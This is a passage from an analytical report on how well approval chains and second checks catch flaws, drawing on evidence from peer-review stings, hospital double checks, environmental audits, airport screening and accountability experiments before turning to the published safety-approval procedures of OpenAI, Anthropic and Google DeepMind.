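The most useful sign of form-only review is that reviewers catch a flaw in the form but miss one in the substance, and this appeared in two of these tests. Coast asked for simpler language in the consent form but not for evidence that the device was safe. Many of Bohannon's reviewers corrected the layout of a paper whose conclusions were worthless. The BMJ reviewers criticised the methods but still missed most of the errors, so their failure was mainly in overlooking flaws, not in checking only the form.

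| Test | Who the reviewers were | Did they know it was a test? | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's device (Kutz) | Three boards with light initial paperwork | No | HHS, then a single board |
| Mandarin net | Notified bodies that the journalists approached | No | Early contact only |
| Bohannon's paper | Open-access journals, nearly half of them under suspicion | No | Reviewers, then an editor |
| Godlee's paper | BMJ reviewers, 53% of whom replied | One group of five did not | One reviewer |
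| Training trial (Schroter and colleagues) | BMJ reviewers who volunteered | Yes | One reviewer |

None of the tests sent a flawed plan through a full chain in which every reviewer had to approve it. Bohannon's came closest. In 16 cases, editors accepted the paper despite reviewers' criticism, which shows that good reviewing at one stage doesn't help if the next stage ignores it. GAO's test had two approvals, but HHS approved only the company and never saw the plan for the device.

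GAO's sample is also too small to give a failure rate. Even if the investigators had picked the three boards at random, one approval in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent. But they chose boards that asked for less initial paperwork, and those boards might also be less careful. The BMJ figures come from hundreds of reviewers and are much more precise, but they describe volunteers reading reports of medical trials. Engineers checking a fuel system might do better or worse.

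These tests also don't show how often strict reviewers would reject sound papers. On the second paper of the training trial, 92 per cent of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76 per cent of the control group. That counts as an improvement because every paper deserved rejection, but a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. The trial would have needed sound papers as well to show whether the training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher.

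A company could better test its own approval chain by sending a file with a missing attachment and an error in the analysis through every stage, mixed in with sound files. Reviewers who asked only for the attachment would show that they were checking the paperwork but not the substance. If the company also hid earlier signatures from some of the later reviewers, chosen at random, it would learn whether seeing those signatures made people look less carefully.

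## Studies of double checks and checklists in everyday work

How many planted flaws reviewers catch is a separate question from whether a second check prevents errors in ordinary work. Hospitals are a good place to study the latter because nurses in many of them double-check medicines all day, so researchers can watch thousands of checks and count the mistakes that still reach patients.

### Two nurses and one dose

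A children's hospital in Sydney required two nurses to check most medicines. The second nurse had to confirm the prescription, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation and the amount in the syringe. Under the written policy, the first nurse was not supposed to share any of these details before the check. If the first nurse says "here's the 5 ml of ibuprofen", the second expects 5 ml and may see that amount even if the syringe holds 6 ml. Researchers call a check "primed" if the second nurse gets such hints and "independent" if not.

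In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses.

| What the nurses did when the policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses nearly always asked a colleague to check, but the colleague's check was almost never independent. The observers counted a check as primed if the first nurse told the colleague even one detail, so some of the 3,296 primed checks may have been mostly independent.

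A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, apart from timing, so an error did not necessarily mean that a child got the wrong medicine. After allowing for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the margin of error ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so a useful benefit is still possible. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independence helps.

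The hospital's own records could not have shown whether the first nurse gave the second nurse the answer, because the two sign off a check by logging in to a computer and the log-ins look the same either way. A 2026 review of research on nurses' compliance, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, likewise warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

A primed check is closer to a common-cause failure than to a form-only review, because the second nurse does look at the medicine but both nurses may be relying on what the first one said. Nurses also skip some substantive checks. At a British children's hospital, observers watched 2,000 doses and found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. A calculation takes longer to check than a label because the nurse has to redo it.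 The pattern did not hold in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff. Participants double-checked the dose more often than any other item, although only 48 per cent did so and the median participant double-checked just one of the seven items.

In Sydney, nurses could choose whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because she is unsure gets a more careful one than a nurse who asks because the policy tells her to. Newer nurses did ask more often, which fits this explanation. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may also have time to measure properly. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but they could hardly adjust for every other difference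 between calm and hectic moments.

### What the trials add

Koyama and colleagues found only 13 studies for their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020). Ten were observational, two were randomised trials in hospitals and one was a randomised trial in a simulated setting. None measured harm to patients. The team concluded there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

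The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP agreed that good studies were scarce but defended independent double checks where hospitals choose them judiciously. This is a fair objection to reading the review as proof that double checks are useless, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

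The two hospital trials had trouble counting errors. In one, nurses on Australian geriatric wards gave 129,234 doses, with 2.1 errors per thousand under double-checking and 3.0 under single-checking. The Sydney observers recorded errors more than 200 times as often. Children's medicines are more complicated and the Sydney study defined errors broadly, but the geriatric trial also relied on charts and staff incident reports, which usually miss most errors. In the other trial, of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for errors by nurses who single-checked. This difference in method would make double-checking look better even if it had no effect.

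Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers plant the errors. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. A third of the double-checking pairs caught a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of the single-checking group. All of the double-checkers caught a wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent of the single-checkers. The two groups handled different medicines, though, and nurses may be more careful with insulin than with a sedative whatever the checking policy.

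A trial published in March 2026 tested properly independent double checks. In simulated medicine rounds with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals each worked under both single and double checking. Single checks caught 66 per cent of the errors and double checks caught 78 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, double checks would have caught 89 per cent, so the second nurse added about half of the gain expected under independence.

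Some errors were probably hard for everyone to spot, but the trial also found signs of reduced effort. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and a second check brought them no significant improvement. Experienced nurses caught 63 per cent of errors alone and 83 per cent with a second check. The contrast between the groups deserves some caution, because experienced nurses caught oddly few errors alone, fewer than the 73 per cent caught by less experienced nurses, and part of their improvement could be chance.

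An independent double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. In Sydney, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which researchers estimated cost one hospital about A$2.7 million a year. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is the protocol for a British study of whether hospitals can feasibly drop unnecessary double checks.

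### A partner at the next desk

Psychologists call shirking on a shared task social loafing. It is hard to isolate on hospital wards, where nurses are also interrupted and may not like to contradict senior colleagues. Laboratory experiments remove most of these other influences.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three jobs from the control room of an imaginary chemical plant. One job was to check an automated system's diagnoses, such as "temperature high", against the raw readings. Checking was optional, and the other two jobs competed for attention. Some participants were solely responsible for the checks, while others shared responsibility with a partner at the next workstation and were told that only the team's result would count. The automated system never made a mistake, so that participants would trust it as people trust reliable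 machines.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| The pair together, counting a diagnosis if either checked it | 125 |
| A pair who each worked as hard as a person alone, if their checks were independent (calculated) | 137 |

People with a partner checked less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. The pair's lead over a single person, 125 to 112, was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the second person added nothing.

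Cymek's later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for participants to find. As mentioned earlier, people working in pairs each found 25 per cent fewer, so a pair found no more than one person working alone. Pairs did better only when their members expected feedback on their own performance. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports an earlier experiment of the same type, in which people with a partner also made fewer checks unless they expected individual feedback.

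In those experiments both people checked at once. Approval chains usually run in sequence, so it matters whether the second person can see the first one's result. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier studies found that second checkers put in less effort when they could see the results of a very reliable first checker, but not when those results were hidden. Two checkers still did better than one in both cases. The paper's own experiments used simulated mammograms, and neither checker put in less effort or found fewer targets when the second could not see the first one's answers.

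### Looking at circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues replaced the first checker with a robot. They asked 42 students to find scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 blurred pictures of circuit boards. Students moved the mouse over a part to bring it into focus, which let the computer record where each student looked and for how long.

Some students worked alone. The others received pictures of boards that a robot appeared to have inspected and marked for defects, but the researchers had placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures. In the last 80, the researchers left five defects unmarked.

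Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result. The researchers suspect that the students with a robot partner looked without fully taking in what they saw.

An organisation that audited its reviewers by logging which pages they opened, and for how long, could have found no difference between two groups even though one missed an average of 1.7 defects and the other 0.8.

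The experiment was small, and the evidence for the gap is not strong. The reported p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the robot made no difference, is 0.029. That seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. All the participants were students, with no career or customer at stake.

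The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students found an average of 3.3 of the other five, so together they found about 98 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for students working alone. The students' reduced attention weakened the second check, but far fewer defects got through overall. If the robot had been mediocre and the students had trusted it just as much, the team could easily have missed more defects than students working alone.

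### Surgical checklists

An operating team using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist is meant to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. The team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared surgical patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced a checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients to 0.8 per cent of 3,955, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

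Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and they reported very high compliance. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the first study, the rate would have been about 0.38 per cent, and a study of this size would have detected that without difficulty.

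One explanation is that Ontario's teams completed the form without doing the checks. Levy and colleagues (2012) showed in *Implementing a surgical checklist* that this can happen. They watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100 per cent completion of the checks due before the first incision. The teams never carried out every item, and on average they did four of 13.

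But Levy and colleagues did not observe Ontario, and other explanations for the missing benefit there are at least as plausible:

- **Less to gain.** Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it. Its teams may have been giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges all along.
- **A different kind of introduction.** The eight hospitals took part in a research project, with local leaders and training. Many Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist under a reporting rule, and three months may have been too short for habits to change.
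- **An exaggerated first result.** Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the study would count in the checklist's favour, including the effect of being watched.

The first study's figures give some support to the last of these. The share of patients who received all six of the safety measures it tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent, so the share who missed at least one fell from 66 to 43 per cent. Even if no patient who received all six ever died, that change would have cut the death rate only from 1.5 to about 1.0 per cent. It actually fell to 0.8 per cent. Better communication within the team, or patients receiving five measures instead of three, could account for the rest of the fall, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

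Observers in Ontario's operating theatres could have distinguished between these explanations by recording whether teams actually went through the checklist. If deaths had fallen only where teams did so, unperformed checks would be the likely problem. If deaths had stayed the same even there, the checklist itself had little to offer those hospitals.

### From minutes to weeks

A nurse checking a syringe can compare it with the dose on the prescription. The hospital safety officer from the earlier example has no such reference when she reads a supplier's test report on an AI system. The report contains no obvious errors, and she has to think of the kidney patients herself. Detection rates from medicine rounds are therefore probably too optimistic for that part of her job.

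A reviewer with three weeks has time to request the raw data or telephone a specialist, while a nurse has six minutes and other patients waiting. Two of the ethics boards in GAO's undercover test asked for missing evidence. A reviewer who sees four plans a year is also less likely to check mechanically than a nurse who checks dozens of doses in a shift, although the work of the officials who processed ten ethics assurances a day was closer to the nurse's.

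The effect of seeing an earlier checker's answer seems more likely to apply to approval chains than any of the percentages. A reviewer late in a chain usually reads the team's own summary first, which primes her much like the second nurse in Sydney. The hospital could make her check more independent by asking her, before she opens the supplier's report, to list the groups of patients that a dosing test should include. She could then compare the report with her list.

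## Experiments that changed reviewers' incentives and feedback

A reviewer who makes her own list before opening the supplier's report still needs a reason to compare the two carefully. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, which gave the auditors a reason not to look at all. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happened when someone else chose and paid the auditors.

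### Auditors chosen by the factories they audited

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the readings to the state regulator in a standard format. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

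Plants in Gujarat paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors were the first reviewers in the chain, and they often made up the substance of their reports. The regulator, which reviewed the reports next, thought them too inaccurate to use, so its review was mostly a formality that checked the paperwork but not the substance.

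The researchers sent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places to find out how false the reports were. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant complying.

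The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew this could happen.
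4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors at these plants were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, which cut the share of false reports from 29 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28 per cent.

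This result is less certain than the one about honesty because it is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

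The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution most, probably because they were most at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest auditing apparently changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on the findings.

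The new rules also had no significant effect on whether plants submitted an audit at all. Around 30 per cent of plants submitted none in a given year.

### What the design can and cannot credit

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and doubted that some would work alone. Paying auditors from a central fund achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee without auditing more carefully. The result fits the prediction that reviewers report more faults when someone other than the party under review pays them, but it does not show that changing who pays would be enough.

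In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms. The auditors also already had the skill to do better, so training them would not have addressed the problem.

The evidence that paying for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began in January 2010. But every auditor at these plants became eligible for them at the same time, so another change that month could have caused the jump.

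A second trial ran alongside the first and tested whether checking more often would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When it chose its own visits, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it suspected most up to ten times a year. In simulations based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An organisation with time for a few extra reviews might likewise do better to review the plans that worry its reviewers more closely than to add a signature to every plan.

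Pollution is easier to check than most of what approval chains review, because someone can measure it again. The hospital in the earlier example could copy the method by rerunning a random fifth of the supplier's 400 test cases. This would expose invented results, but it would not reveal that the test cases left out kidney patients, because the rerun would use the same healthy patients.

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a rule in 2015 and also began rechecking their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's national audit rules now assign auditors at random too. Adopting these rules doesn't show that the effect lasts. The trial ran for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors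 and the people rechecking them might eventually start to collude.

### Planted bombs in real suitcases

The Gujarat rechecks worked partly because violations were common. When flaws are rare, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

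Airport security screeners may never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get regular feedback on whether they caught the planted items, and the airport records their hit rates. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

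Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88 per cent of planted threat images. This hit rate does not show whether planting images improves the detection of real threats. An airport could test that by sending real test objects past screeners who get planted images and screeners who do not, then comparing how many each group detects.

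Laboratory evidence suggests that planting targets for reviewers to find could help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of searching in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Afterwards the volunteers missed fewer targets, even when targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. But rarity had mainly made people reluctant to report a target, without making them worse at telling targets from harmless objects, so a remedy that makes them readier to report one will also produce more false alarms.

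Planted images lose some of their value if screeners can recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from the airport where they worked. The screeners considered 34 per cent unrealistic, either because the object looked pasted in or because no terrorist would hide it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They considered 65 per cent unrealistic when the object was among loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent when it was inside a bag.

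Even if the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88 per cent would mean that they caught about 82 per cent of the others. The unrealistic images therefore need not have distorted the hit rate much. A more serious danger is that screeners learn to look for signs that an image was pasted in, instead of looking for bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the images inside cluttered bags, where an inserted object looks natural.

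Planting flaws could also change a reviewer's incentives. In the earlier game, a reviewer who thought flaws very rare was better off signing without looking than spending an hour examining the file. Suppose her employer plants a flaw in one file out of ten, and missing one means a 16-hour retraining course. Signing without looking now adds an average of 1.6 hours of retraining, which is more than the hour an examination takes, so she should examine the file. This holds however many colleagues also review the file, provided that the employer records who missed the flaw.

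A safety report is harder to fake convincingly than a suitcase, as GAO's undercover team found when two ethics boards asked questions. An organisation could instead change one number in a genuine file and tell the reviewers afterwards, but it would need a reliable way to correct the number before anyone acted on it.

### Having to justify a judgement

A cheaper remedy is to tell reviewers that they will have to explain their decisions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when this improves judgement. They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed person whose views they do not know. It also helps if that person has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy and wants to know how the judgement was reached.

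Approval chains often lack these conditions. If everyone knows that the chief executive wants to launch on Friday, approval is the easiest opinion to justify. People who have committed to a position also tend to look for arguments that they were right, so a reviewer who learns of an audit after signing may spend her effort improving the file.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested how accountability affected students doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to make errors by relying on the aid. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same benefit. This suggests that questioning reviewers only about missed deadlines probably won't lead them to find more flaws.

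The effect did not clearly carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes misled them. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That feeling may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Telling professionals that they are accountable may add little if they already hold themselves responsible.

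Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015) lists studies that linked it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability could lead advertising agency staff to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate.

This resembles defensive record-keeping, but neither the agency staff nor the pilots had to build a file to protect themselves. The claim that accountability makes reviewers do this therefore remains an inference from how people behave when they want to look right. The inference is strongest where an organisation judges reviewers by whether they followed the procedure. In the experiments, being accountable for the process usually means explaining one's reasoning, whereas in an office it can mean showing that every box is ticked.

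### The price in time and good plans

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The costs include the rechecks, the auditors' extra work and new pollution-control equipment, but not the cost of running that equipment. The benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does. The reforms might still be worthwhile even if these figures are far off.

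This estimate leaves out two other drawbacks of an approval chain. A slow approval can delay a useful product for months, whereas the plants kept running while the auditors worked. Stricter reviewers may also reject more good plans. The Gujarat auditors showed no sign of overreacting on average, since their readings under the new rules were still slightly lower than the colleges'. But they were taking instrument readings, and someone judging a safety argument has more room to err on the side of refusal.

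Suppose that planting fake flawed plans among the real ones raises the share of flawed plans a reviewer catches from 50 to 70 per cent, but also raises the share of good plans she rejects from 10 to 15 per cent. If one real plan in ten is flawed, she will stop 20 more flawed plans in every thousand and reject 45 more good ones. Ignoring the time she spends on the fakes, that is worthwhile if approving a flawed plan does more than about two and a quarter times the harm of rejecting a good one. The trade-off is easier to justify in airport screening, where a false alarm usually delays a passenger by a few minutes while someone searches the bag.

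### Which remedies have a test behind them

The table compares remedies that people often propose for approval chains with the nearest experiments described so far. None of the experiments used a full chain in which every reviewer had to agree.

| Remedy | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop applicants choosing and paying reviewers | Gujarat audits, as part of a package | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance; the separate effect is unknown |
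| Redo a random sample of reviews | The same package | As above |
| Pay reviewers for accuracy | Gujarat, second year, with no separate comparison group | Reported pollution rose when the bonuses began |
| Check more often, at random | Gujarat inspections | Compliance rose slightly |
| Plant known flaws | Laboratory searches with bursts of common targets | Fewer misses, at the price of more false alarms |
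| Make reviewers justify decisions | Simulated flights | Helped students; no significant effect on pilots |
| Give reviewers individual feedback | Shared monitoring tasks in the laboratory | Removed the loss of effort from having a partner |
| Train reviewers | BMJ training trial | Up to one more of nine major errors found |
| Make the second check independent | Simulated medicine rounds | 78% of errors caught, against 66% for a single check |
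| Name one responsible signatory | None of these experiments varied it | Indirect evidence only |
| Use fewer stages | None of these experiments varied it | Comparisons without random assignment |

The closest evidence on using a single named signatory comes from the chemical-plant simulation, in which people checked more when they were solely responsible. But a pair still covered at least as much between them, so replacing the pair with one diligent person would not obviously have been an improvement. Naming one person while keeping the other reviewers is a different remedy, and it could lead the others to check less.

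The evidence for fewer stages comes mostly from comparisons like GAO's between ordinary and classified weapons programmes, which differed in more than the number of levels. The reforms after the Nimrod crash, which included shorter documents and a new regulator, are also weak evidence because the ministry introduced them everywhere, without a comparison group.

An organisation that approves hundreds of similar changes a year could test whether fewer stages work as well. It could send a random half of its low-risk changes through two reviewers and the rest through four, then count the faults that reached users and the sound changes that it delayed or rejected in each group. This test is feasible for routine software updates but not for weapons programmes, which are too few and too different from one another.

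## AI developers' approval rules and outside reviews of their safety documents

Releases of the most advanced AI models are also too few and too different from one another for an experiment of that kind. Outsiders can instead study the rules developers publish and the safety documents they write. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published enough to show part of their approval chain.

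### OpenAI: advisers recommend and executives decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could create new risks of severe harm, for example in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two thresholds. A model at the High level, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model at the Critical level, which could open new routes, also needs them during development.

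The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can override the group's advice.

The group has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is a question of substance, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover how it does this. The description would fit a group that reran some of the tests or one that read a summary by the team that wanted to launch.

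OpenAI may soon change these rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was preparing a new version of the framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still cited the existing framework when the company first classed a model as Critical. The separate legal compliance document that OpenAI (2026) published in May did not replace the framework either.

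### Anthropic: two people approve the risk report

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July describes more of the approval chain. Its main document is the Risk Report, which covers what Anthropic's models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

| Stage | Who | What they have to do | Can they block? |
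|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic's subject experts | Assess the risks and write the report | No |
| Feedback | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | Look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence | No |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to do | Yes |
| Notification | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors | Receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback | Only in one kind of case |
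| External review | An independent organisation, in some cases | Publish an opinion on the report | No |
| Annual compliance review | A third party | Check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | No |

The board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

As written, the feedback stage is a substantive review. The drafters may use the comments to improve the report, but they do not have to fix the problems reviewers find. The two approvers then receive the comments with the report, which protects them from what happened in the Robodebt case, where the Cabinet committee received a proposal without the lawyers' objection. However, no reviewer has to repeat an evaluation at any stage. Outside parties run some of the evaluations "as appropriate", and Anthropic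 decides when that is.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release, so a new model doesn't have to wait for one. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff may have been using it for weeks before the analysis appears. The next Risk Report then has to discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

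### When Anthropic has to bring in outsiders

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a report only if two conditions are both met. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions for themselves.

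The Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, but it had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also said then that AI had not doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, so its models had probably not reached the "highly capable" threshold. Outside reviews of its reports have therefore been largely voluntary so far.

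The rules on choosing reviewers address some of the problems the Gujarat trial found when factories chose their own auditors. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation must not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice. But Anthropic selects the candidates, and the policy does not specify who pays the reviewers.

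The reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment on whether it contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. This is a serious review of the argument, but the reviewers are not required to run their own tests and have no right to the underlying data.

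External reviewers may also receive the report too late to affect the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the company sends it to the reviewers within a week of sending it to those two bodies. Anthropic hopes to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, and may require this later.

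The annual compliance review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers can find bypasses by checking whether a required report exists and whether the right people approved it, but this does not show whether the report was any good.

Anthropic's own account of its first year under the policy shows the difference. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls, including a set of evaluations that the company completed three days late. It also admits that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Anyone with a calendar could have found the late evaluations, but finding the weak ones required someone who knew how to test a model. (Anthropic judged that neither had created much risk.)

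Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has become harder to check by form alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has mostly called for a "strong argument" that the risks are low. It commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though Anthropic says it might pause in others.

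Anthropic dropped its lists of safeguards because it found them too rigid for future models, and it accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. A list could also become outdated while every item on it was still checked off. But reviewing an argument takes more judgment than checking a list, so the quality of the reviewers now matters more.

### Six outsiders review a DeepMind safety case

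Google DeepMind tests its models against thresholds for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend). If a model stays below an early-warning threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests is also below the main threshold. The company can therefore rely partly on an earlier model's results when it assesses a new one.

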